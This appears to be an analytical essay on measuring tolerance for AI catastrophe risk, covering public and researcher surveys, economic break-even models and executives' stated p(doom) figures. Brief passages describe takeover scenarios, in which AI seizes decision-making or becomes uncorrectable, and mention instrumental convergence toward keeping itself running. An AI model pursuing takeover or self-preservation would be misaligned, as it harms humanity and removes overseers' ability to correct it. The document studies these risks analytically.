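Informal American polls suggest that the benefits offered in these trade-offs don't appeal to many people. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a series of paid polls with a few hundred respondents each. Only 51% favoured a post-scarcity society, one with plenty for everyone. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, while 75% thought it was bad. When asked about AI that improves itself, which could well lead to superintelligence, 12% called it a good idea. These are cheap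 polls, and the two AI questions went to different samples. But if about half of Americans don't favour abundance even when it carries no risk, many respondents won't value it when a survey offers it as a reward.

Choice experiments are a standard tool in economics for measuring how much of one thing people will give up for another. Respondents repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several features at once, and researchers estimate the trade-offs from many such choices. For AI, one future might have a 0.1% chance of extinction, 10 extra years of life and a 5-year wait, and the other a 0.01% chance of extinction, no extra years and no wait. If the choices show that adding 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk makes a future less attractive by the same amount as removing 10 years of life, then each extra year is worth 0.01 percentage points of risk to the average respondent.

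No published choice experiment appears to have done this with AI extinction risk. One that did would improve on SARA's third trade, which bundles climate change with longer life and so can't show which of them influenced people's choices. But respondents would face the same difficulties with tiny probabilities in every pair, and those who refuse any extinction risk would always pick the safer future, so their choices would reveal no exchange rate.

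### What a self-interested person would accept

Economic models offer a benchmark for these answers. With just a few assumptions, they can show the highest risk worth taking for someone who cares only about her own life and consumption (what she can buy and use).

Call her present consumption 1, and let u(1) be the value she gets from a year of living at that level. Death is worth 0. If AI is built, there is a chance *d* that she dies immediately along with everyone else, and otherwise her consumption rises to *B* times its present level for the rest of her life. Building is worthwhile when

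(1 − d) × u(B) ≥ u(1)

The number of years she has left appears on both sides and cancels. The break-even risk is therefore

d = 1 − u(1) / u(B)

Two of her preferences determine the result. The first is how much she values a year of life relative to a year's consumption. The calculation assumes a ratio of 6, so someone who spends $50,000 a year values a year of life at $300,000. The second is curvature, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With curvature 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption. With curvature 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and with curvature 3 an eighth.

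These functions fit both assumptions:

- Curvature 1: u(c) = 6 + ln(c)
- Curvature 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c
- Curvature 3: u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

Each utility function equals 6 at present consumption. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in consumption gives u(10) = 8.3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

| Curvature | Consumption doubles | Rises 10-fold | Rises 100-fold | Rises without limit |
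|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 43% | 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

When curvature is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At curvature 2 the ceiling is 7, so a person already at 6 has little to gain from getting richer. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough rise in wealth can justify almost any gamble. Under logarithmic utility, it would take a 20-fold rise in wealth to justify the one-in-three chance of doom mentioned in the Effective Altruism Forum exchange.

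The model tolerates more risk when the assumed value of life is lower. The highest figure that Blasco and Chichilnisky cite, $7 million, spread over 40 remaining years, is only 3.5 times a $50,000 income. At that ratio, someone would accept a risk of about 40%, 20% or 12% for a tenfold rise, depending on which of the three curvatures is used. So even the cautious versions of the model give tolerances several times higher than the 1% risk that half of SARA's respondents refused.

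### Longer lives

The table leaves out the years of life that SARA offered. The economist Charles Jones considers gains in life expectancy in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which weighs faster growth against the danger that AI kills everyone. When growth is the only benefit, his results depend heavily on curvature, as they do here. But when people risk years of life to gain years of life, the falling value of extra consumption doesn't affect the trade, so even people with high curvature may accept a large risk.

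In the simple model, a 45-year-old who has 40 years left, and would have 60 if AI went well, breaks even at a risk of 1 − 40/60, or 33%, with no rise in consumption. Adding the tenfold rise in consumption raises her break-even risk to 52%, 42% or 38%, depending on curvature, a much narrower spread than the 28%, 13% and 8% from consumption alone. If she discounts future years at 2% a year, the 33% falls to about 21%, because the extra years come only at the end.

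By the same logic, a 1% risk would be worth taking for any gain of more than about five months, but half of the Australians rejected that risk for a gain of 20 years and a solution to climate change.

The model also predicts that older people should accept more risk. A 70-year-old with 17 years left would more than double her remaining life and breaks even at a 54% risk, compared with 24% for a 20-year-old with 63 years left. Splitting SARA's answers by age would easily test whether respondents were thinking about their own lifespans, although older people might also worry more about grandchildren.

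The website *Should we build ASI* sets a 10% chance of extinction against cures, riches and life for as long as anyone wants. If the riches mean a ten-million-fold rise in wealth, someone with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of about 73% even without the longer life. Someone with a curvature of 3 would accept only 8%, and so would reject the 10% risk unless the longer life were counted. Anyone who votes no is therefore either unmoved by the promise of a very long life or isn't reasoning as the model assumes.

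### Counting the people who come later

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model the choice facing a planner who acts for humanity and so has more to lose than a 45-year-old. The planner adds up human welfare over an unlimited future, giving distant years somewhat less weight. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would spend a great deal to remove even a low probability of extinction. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer never to build transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

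Their conclusion reverses only if utility has no upper limit. In that case, as in Jones's model, the wealth from a good outcome can outweigh the loss of everyone's future, though the planner would still pay very large sums to lower the risk.

A stripped-down example shows why the horizon matters. It uses curvature 2 and is much simpler than Growiec and Prettner's own model. Suppose consumption would grow at a rate *g* without AI, and that AI would raise it immediately to the point where more adds nothing. The planner discounts the future at a rate *r*. The break-even risk works out as

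d = r / (7 × (r + g))

With no growth, the planner's limit is 1/7, or about 14%, the same as the self-interested person's. With growth of 2% a year, it falls to 4.8% at a discount rate of 1% and to 0.7% at a discount rate of 0.1%. Growth would eventually have made people rich without AI, so AI mostly brings the wealth forward, whereas extinction removes every later generation. The more the planner cares about those generations, the less risk earlier wealth can justify.

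Logarithmic utility reverses this result. If AI raises growth from 2% to 20% a year, the low end of the range Growiec and Prettner give for historical growth in computing hardware, the planner with a 1% discount rate would accept a 69% risk, and the more patient one 87%. Caring more about the future thus raises the tolerable risk if extra wealth keeps improving lives forever, and lowers it otherwise. I doubt survey respondents have a settled view on that, and nobody has measured utility at 100 times present incomes.

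The discount rate can also represent a constant yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as a pandemic. That chance enters the calculation in the same way because it makes distant generations less likely to exist. If it were 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years.

Jones models the danger as a single gamble at the start. Growiec and Prettner also include the possibility that an AI's goals are right at first but later go wrong and can't be corrected, which raises the total risk. Their model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise it further.

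### Why people accept less than the models allow

Somebody who refuses a 1% risk in exchange for 20 extra years of life may be confused, but she may also doubt the offer or have concerns that the self-interested model leaves out. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one part of the question for a random half of the sample.

Commenters on *my hobby running deranged surveys* argued that people dislike offers that sound too good to be true. One compared the questions to a phone call offering to halve your car insurance, where nearly everyone would hang up even though they would like the saving. Another said some people they know can't answer yes to a hypothetical they think is impossible.

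Disbelief in the promised benefit could explain the SARA result on its own only if it were nearly total. If the 45-year-old thinks she has a chance *q* of getting the 20 years when no catastrophe happens, she should accept a 1% risk whenever *q* is above about 2%. Researchers could test for disbelief by offering half the sample a modest benefit, such as two more years of life, instead of 20. If more people accept the smaller offer, credibility is the problem. A control question would also help: "If a free and perfectly safe pill gave you 20 more healthy years, would you take it?" People who say no may be refusing the 1% risk because they don't want the extra years.

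In the planner's calculation, caring about descendants can greatly lower the tolerable risk. Researchers could test this using the two catastrophes from Schubert and colleagues' experiment, showing half the sample the one that kills 80% of people and the other half the one that kills everyone. If the second group accepted much less risk, that would suggest concern for the generations that extinction would prevent.

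**Risk imposed on others.** Concern for other people doesn't by itself reduce the acceptable risk, because they would share the benefits as well as the danger. A moral rule like the forum commenter's does reduce it. To test this, researchers could offer people in one group 20 more years of life in return for a 1% chance of dying, with no risk to anyone else. They could offer a second group 20 more years for everyone in return for a 1% chance that everyone dies. The model predicts the same answer from both groups, so fewer acceptances in the second would measure the force of the moral rule, mixed with some concern for descendants. Judging by Chanel's pill experiment, many people in the first group would refuse too.

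The break-even formula compares building AI now with never building it. SARA's delay question offered a third option, building it later. A respondent who remembers that option may refuse a risk she would take if the only choice were now or never. The table applies the same model to the 45-year-old with 40 years left, assuming that consumption rises tenfold and that any catastrophe strikes when the AI is built. It expresses the value of each option as an equivalent number of years at today's living standard.

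| Curvature | Build now, 5% risk | Wait 10 years, 0.5% risk | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 43.7 | 44.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 40 |

A self-interested person is close to indifferent about the 10-year delay, and slightly prefers it if her curvature is 2 or 3, so the 80% support for it doesn't clearly conflict with the models. With a 50-year delay, she would die before the benefits arrived, and in every version of the model she does better if AI is built now. Many adults are older than 45 and have even less to gain by waiting that long. Majority support for the 50-year delay is probably the best evidence in SARA that people are thinking beyond their own lives, provided that they took in the number.

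Researchers could tell half the sample that the AI will be built either this year or never, and tell the other half that it can be delayed for 10 years. If more people in the first group accept the AI, the difference would show how much of the second group's refusal was a preference for waiting.

**Disbelief in the stated risk.** This problem runs in the other direction, because people may not believe that the danger is as low as 1%. Most respondents to a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 thought AI would surpass ordinary people's abilities and might one day destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Someone who puts the chance at 15%, the median in Rethink Priorities' poll, may well answer a question about a 1% risk as though the risk were 15%. Asking respondents afterwards what risk they had in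 mind would catch some of this, as would giving half the sample a reason to believe the figure, for instance that independent inspectors had confirmed it.

A single survey could run several of these tests at once by assigning each change independently. With 933 people, each test would still compare two groups of about 466, but detecting whether two changes reinforce each other would take a far larger sample.

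### Promised benefits, unnamed recipients

Questions that ask people to trade catastrophe risk for a benefit usually give the catastrophe a probability but treat the benefit as certain. "A 1% risk in return for a cure" implies a 99% chance of the cure, which no AI developer can promise.

Growiec and Prettner illustrate how much this matters by splitting doom into steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over decision-making with probability p₂. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability p₃, and if they are right, it still can't be corrected later with probability p₄. The chance of doom is

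p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

and the chance of the very good outcome, in which the AI takes over and stays beneficial, is p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). If all four probabilities are 50%, doom has a 19% chance and the very good outcome only 6%. If the AI is certain to arrive, takes over with probability 80%, and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%, doom has a 15% chance and the very good outcome 65%. The doom figures are similar, but a self-interested person with logarithmic utility, offered a tenfold rise in consumption in the very good outcome and nothing otherwise, should refuse the first gamble and take the second. A survey that stated only the risk would treat them as nearly the same. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations, and they know of no expert estimates of the separate steps.

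The wording of the benefit can also change how people understand it. Commenters on the LessWrong post listed earlier surveys about living longer with very different results, and support was higher when the question guaranteed good health. People might read "extending lifespans by 20 years" as 20 more years of being 60 or as 20 more years in a nursing home.

The question also doesn't specify whose lifespans would be extended. A respondent could assume that everyone gets the treatment, or that rich people get it first and she never does, in which case she would be risking her life for somebody else's benefit. Questions about money have the same problem, since one commenter thought that nobody would be better off if everybody gained the same amount. To fix this, a survey could tell half the sample that "Every person alive would receive the treatment free of charge by 2050" and the other half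 that it would be sold at a price most people could afford only after 20 years, which is closer to how new medicines have usually spread.

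## Asking AI researchers and policymakers

AI researchers work with probabilities, so they should find it easier than most people to say how high a chance of catastrophe they would accept. But the main surveys of researchers have mostly covered their forecasts, worries, priorities and preferred pace of AI development. The reported results of six of these surveys, which had more than 11,000 respondents in total, include no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Some of the answers still bear on risk tolerance, especially those about pace.

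### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". The question was part of the survey that produced the median extinction estimate of 5%. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The team had invited every researcher it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and 15% took part.

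AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

| Preferred speed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 34% for both "faster" answers |
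| Much faster | 15.6% | |

The 2024 figures add up to only 97%, and Portfolio doesn't explain the gap. In 2023, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower. In 2024, 34% wanted each. The share who wanted slower progress hardly changed, but the share who chose "much slower" nearly doubled. That rise is too large to explain by chance, even if AI Impacts showed the question to only a quarter of each sample. If so few people saw it, the fall in the share who wanted faster progress could be chance.

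"Current speed" also meant something different in each survey. In the first, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and in the second, by 2042. Someone who expected faster progress in 2024 than in 2023, but whose preferred speed hadn't changed, would have moved towards "slower".

The instruction about all projects is useful because, without it, a researcher who wanted slower progress might still answer "faster" for fear that a rival country would get ahead. But respondents couldn't choose to stop, and the question didn't specify how much safer a slower pace would be, so the answers can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe that respondents would accept.

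The researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled between the surveys, from 5% to 10%, but support for slower progress didn't grow. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 63% preferred the current speed or a faster one. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have done both.

Some of these people might accept a 10% chance of disaster, but others could choose "faster" while considering 10% far too high. They may think that slowing down wouldn't make AI any safer and would only postpone the benefits. Or they may prefer to reduce the danger by other means, such as AI safety research, which 72% of respondents in 2024 wanted more of.

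Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping. If this is the same poll, more than a tenth of its respondents favoured stopping.

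With 103 respondents, the margin of error on 40% is nearly 10 points, so the result is consistent with the 34% who wanted slower progress in 2024. Cybernews also asked only about the most advanced systems, during weeks when industry insiders were warning about AI almost daily, according to Portfolio. Researchers' opinions may well have shifted since 2024, but this poll isn't enough to establish that.

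### Priorities, worries and benefits

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Asked to choose between two priorities, 77% put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% chose AGI.

This result may not show caution, because the question attached no number to "acceptable". A member who would tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe and a member who would tolerate a one-in-a-billion chance could both choose the first priority. The 23% who chose to pursue AGI directly may also want it to be safe. Some members may have rejected the pursuit of AGI as a waste of money rather than as a danger, since 76% in the same survey thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

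Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) asked 2,352 AI scientists how they saw AI's risks and benefits, and compared their views with the public's. About 8% of the scientists they contacted responded. The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues give the size of each group.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
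|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Risk tolerance is hardest to guess for the two in five AI scientists who are ambivalent, seeing both a lot of benefit and a lot of risk in AI. Someone who sees little benefit has no reason to accept any risk, and the question barely arises for someone who sees little risk. The ambivalent scientists must have some point at which the risk becomes too high, but their answers don't show where it is.

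O'Donovan and colleagues ran a still larger survey in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers posted to a preprint repository and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use, 9.9% about misuse, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs. They see this as a corrective to the attention that long-term dangers receive.

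The 3.4% is a fair measure of what comes to mind first, though it depends somewhat on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories, and adding them gives at most 8.4%, still a small minority. Only 1.6% named the speed of development as their main worry, and 1.0% worried that progress would stall. But a person's greatest worry is weak evidence of how much risk she would accept. A researcher who fears deepfakes most, because they are already here, might also refuse a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

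In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. About half of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable, and this group was much more likely than the rest to agree that AI development should go as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of the rest). People who take advanced AI seriously seem to expect both more benefit and more danger from it, so wanting faster development doesn't necessarily mean thinking the danger is small.

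### What researchers know about the danger

A researcher who has never come across the arguments for catastrophic risk might tolerate the risk only because she is unaware of it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between knowledge and concern. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%).

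Field asked respondents how well they knew terms from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it, which his results contradict.) Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

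Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. His data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, that people who are already worried read more about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field took part in. There were at most about ten of them, but they knew the terms and were very worried, which by itself would produce some correlation between familiarity and worry. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found no statistically significant change in their views.

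In his survey, he asked when we should build AGI, which is close to a question about acceptance. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". There was little agreement within the other professions or between them.

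Respondents' preferred timing for building AGI correlated with their beliefs about control. Field asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who would never build it averaged 1.8. Someone who believes we can always turn off AIs can want AGI next year and still have a very low risk tolerance, because he thinks the risk is small. Field could have separated risk tolerance from beliefs about control by asking, for example, "Suppose you knew that there was a 1% chance of losing control of AGI permanently. When should we build it?"

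### How an estimate becomes a limit

The MIT survey of 272 experts shows how easily readers can mistake a risk estimate for a risk tolerance. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. According to MIT and IDM, the panel came from 37 countries and included academics, company risk managers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and AI policymakers from national governments.

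The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are.

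MIT's team then compares these estimates with the risk-management frameworks that treat 10% over five years as "intolerable". The comparison is sensible, but the panel supplied only the estimates, and the limit came from the frameworks. A reader who confuses the two will conclude that AI experts consider 10% the most anyone should tolerate, or that they consider today's risk intolerable. Some surely do, but an expert who estimated 12% for some risk might accept it for the sake of medical progress, and another who estimated 6% might find that outrageous.

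If 10% were the experts' limit, they would tolerate any risk below it, and nothing in the published results suggests that they would. The panel also estimated the risks if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In that case, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% and the other 19 were between 5% and 10%. A 10% limit would make those 19 tolerable, including any with a 9% chance of killing more than a million people.

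Press coverage can add a further mistake. NDTV reported that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. But the panel judged 24 risks separately, and the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is higher than the chance for any single one unless they all happen together. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

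1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The 85% figure is too high because the risks overlap a good deal. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", for example, could describe the same event. The panel's answers imply something between 10% and a much larger number, and they can't be reduced to one figure without knowing how the risks are related.

Researchers could use a Delphi panel to ask experts directly how much risk is acceptable. Each expert would name a limit, read the others' reasons and answer again. Agreement on a limit would mean less than agreement on a forecast, which may come from experts pooling what they know about the world. Experts who agree on a limit may have persuaded one another with good arguments or simply moved towards the middle, and no later event can show which.

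### Who answers and who refuses

Most of the people invited to each of these surveys didn't respond. In 2023, Grace paid respondents about $50 each and sent a deliberately vague invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing. They report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. The published numbers account for both figures. Of the 99,516 people O'Donovan and colleagues invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis.

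Some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and 12 did. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences such as the results helping campaigns to slow AI down. People with that motive would probably have answered "current speed" or "faster". People who work on AI safety, by contrast, are keen to take part, and a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited.

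Grace defends the 5% median by noting that researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same figure. That defence doesn't extend to the question about pace, where the camps were nearly equal and a modest bias could decide which one is larger. In 2023, about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, which Grace treats as a rough upper bound on the share of safety researchers. If all of them wanted slower progress, removing them would lower the "slower" share from 35% to 27% and raise the "faster" share from 38% to 43%. The median answer would still be "current speed", so that result is fairly safe, but the claim that researchers are evenly split on pace could be wrong.

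Other gaps have smaller or less certain effects. Women responded to the 2023 survey at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and those who responded thought extinction or disempowerment was more likely.

Employees of the leading AI companies are probably the most important missing group. AI Impacts finds its respondents through conferences and a journal where those companies publish less and less, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and academia, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation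 of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Including more company staff in the large surveys would therefore probably raise expectations of rapid change. The effect on answers about pace is much less clear, because someone who expects explosive growth might welcome it or fear it.

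### Expertise and other people's risk

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers wouldn't show why their answer should count for more than anyone else's, but there is a decent case that it should. Researchers know what the systems can do and how they fail, and a person who doesn't understand a risk can hardly be said to accept it. Grace adds that every AI policy rests on somebody's guess about the future, so it may as well be an informed one. Researchers also build the systems, so if most of them refused to build one at a given level of risk, that would matter just as it does when engineers refuse to sign off on a bridge.

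But Grace and colleagues themselves warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as having privileged access to the truth about the future. They also advise scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Researchers' careers depend on AI, and they would share the danger with eight billion people who have no such stake. MIT's panel judged the public and AI users to be among the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with them.

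Both arguments are stronger if one separates estimates of risk from limits on it. Knowing how AI works helps people judge how likely a catastrophe is, and probably which benefits are realistic, but it doesn't help them decide how many lives a cure for cancer is worth risking. In nuclear power, for example, engineers calculate the chance of core damage, and a public regulator sets the highest chance it will allow.

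Researchers may accept more risk than the public because they know more about AI's benefits, and that would be a reason to give some weight to the limits they set on risk. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio. But if the experts are optimistic because they like their work, their limits deserve no special weight.

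A survey could help explain any difference in the risk that researchers and the public accept by asking both groups the same question, with the benefit and the probability of catastrophe stated. If researchers accepted more risk only when the benefit was left vague, the difference would come from their expectations. If they still accepted more when both groups were promised the same cure, it would come from their values or interests, where their expertise gives them no more authority than anyone else.

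### Policymakers

Legislators and officials would set the limit on other people's behalf, so their tolerance matters in a way that a researcher's doesn't. The MIT panel included some of them, but they gave only estimates of risk, which the headline results pool with everyone else's. Neither that study nor the surveys of researchers measures how much risk legislators, officials or advisers in the US, the UK or the EU would tolerate, or how fast they want AI to advance.

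Measuring how much risk members of the US Congress will accept would be difficult. If 10% of the 535 members answered, matching the response rate among researchers for AI Impacts in 2024, the sample would be about 54 people, with a margin of error of around 13 points. That is too few people to split into groups that each see a different probability, so each member would have to name a number or work down an odds ladder. Many would send the questions to their staff.

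Politicians also have a reason of their own to avoid naming a number, since an election opponent could use it against them. A minister who said she would accept a 0.1% chance of human extinction, for example, would be accepting 8 million expected deaths. Anonymity would help, as it does in a Delphi study. Asking for two figures would also help, the highest risk she would accept herself and the highest she would vote to allow. If the second were much lower, it might mean that she thinks she has no right to gamble with her constituents' lives, or that she is worried about the next election.

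## Inferring tolerance from what AI company heads say and do

The heads of AI companies have avoided naming a chance of catastrophe they would accept, but several have said how likely they think a catastrophe is, and they continue to build AI. Critics often infer that someone who sees a 20% chance of disaster and keeps building must find that chance acceptable. This argument treats conduct as revealed preference, and whether it holds depends on what the person meant by 20% and what would happen if they stopped building.

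### The stated probabilities

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his best-known figure at a conference in Washington in September 2025. Asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). "Really, really badly" could mean extinction, but it could also mean a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that most people survive.

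Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given nearly the same range of odds since 2024, but for different events. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*. In Riyadh he gave the same range for AI that "goes bad". He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) notes in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about killer robots annihilating humanity, he added a deadline, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*.

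The table lists these and other statements. Every figure is a risk estimate.

| Person | Occasion | Event | Chance | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Axios summit, 17 September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Abundance Summit, 2024 | AI threatens humanity's existence | 10–20% | None given |
| Elon Musk | Riyadh conference, October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | None given |
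| Elon Musk | Ted Cruz's podcast, March 2025 | Robots annihilate humanity | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | 5 to 10 years |
| Elon Musk | X Takeover event, 2025 | A "situation like Terminator" | About 10% | None given |
| Elon Musk | Interview with *The Economist*, undated | AI and robots annihilate humanity | 10–20% | None given |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Lex Fridman's podcast, 2025 | Doom | "Pretty high" | None given |
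| Chief AI officer, Google DeepMind | Fortune article, August 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | "Not zero" | None given |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Axios article, September 2026 | Doom | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Post on X, 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Next decade |

Gigafact has the transcript of the X Takeover remark, and Fong describes the interview with *The Economist* in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*. Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that the DeepMind executive disagreed with Musk's predictions, though "not zero" is consistent with almost any number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is the source for both LeCun's comparison and Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%.

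The table does not include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects the figures that alarmed the public in September 2026, including Musk's and Amodei's, but none from him.

Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he posted his figure a day after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for solving this problem in superintelligence. He was giving a personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he later said the risk from existing models was low. In the table, only his statement and Musk's answer to Cruz include an outcome, a number and a deadline.

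Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself estimated the probability of AI catastrophe, told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing the estimates directly and marks the heads of AI companies as having a conflict of interest.

### What continuing reveals

Suppose a company head does believe in her number. Call the chance of catastrophe *c* if her company continues and *s* if it stops. By continuing, she accepts

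extra risk = c − s

in return for whatever continuing brings. The step from "20% and still building" to "accepts 20%" assumes that *s* is zero, so that the whole danger would vanish if this one company shut down. The table shows what happens to the inference when *s* is larger, taking *c* as 20% and the catastrophe as the death of all 8 billion people.

| Risk if the company stops | Extra risk from continuing | Change in expected deaths |
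|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 1.6 billion more |
| 15% | 5 points | 400 million more |
| 19% | 1 point | 80 million more |
| 21% | −1 point | 80 million fewer |

In the last row, the head thinks that if she stops, less careful rivals will lead and the total risk will rise to 21%. Continuing lowers the risk by her own estimate, so we can't infer from her decision to continue that she finds a 20% risk acceptable. She might refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if she could decide for the whole world. Similarly, a surgeon can operate on a patient who has a 20% chance of dying in surgery and a 21% chance of dying without it, without considering a 20% death rate acceptable.

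When continuing adds risk, a company head's decision to continue gives only a lower bound on their tolerance. A head who accepts five extra percentage points of risk might have accepted ten.

The timing of the danger also matters, because Hubinger's 10% concerns systems that nobody has built. A company head who agrees with him can train this year's model at very little risk and intend to stop before the dangerous one. She has then accepted only the risk from this year's model and the chance that she won't manage to stop later. That chance could be large, since a company that has borrowed money and hired staff on the promise of the next model will find it harder to stop each year.

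Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, offered two explanations for why companies keep building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must build it themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, the first group has a low estimate of the risk and the second sees little extra risk in continuing. Both groups could then keep building AI without a high tolerance for risk, and an observer would see them doing the same thing.

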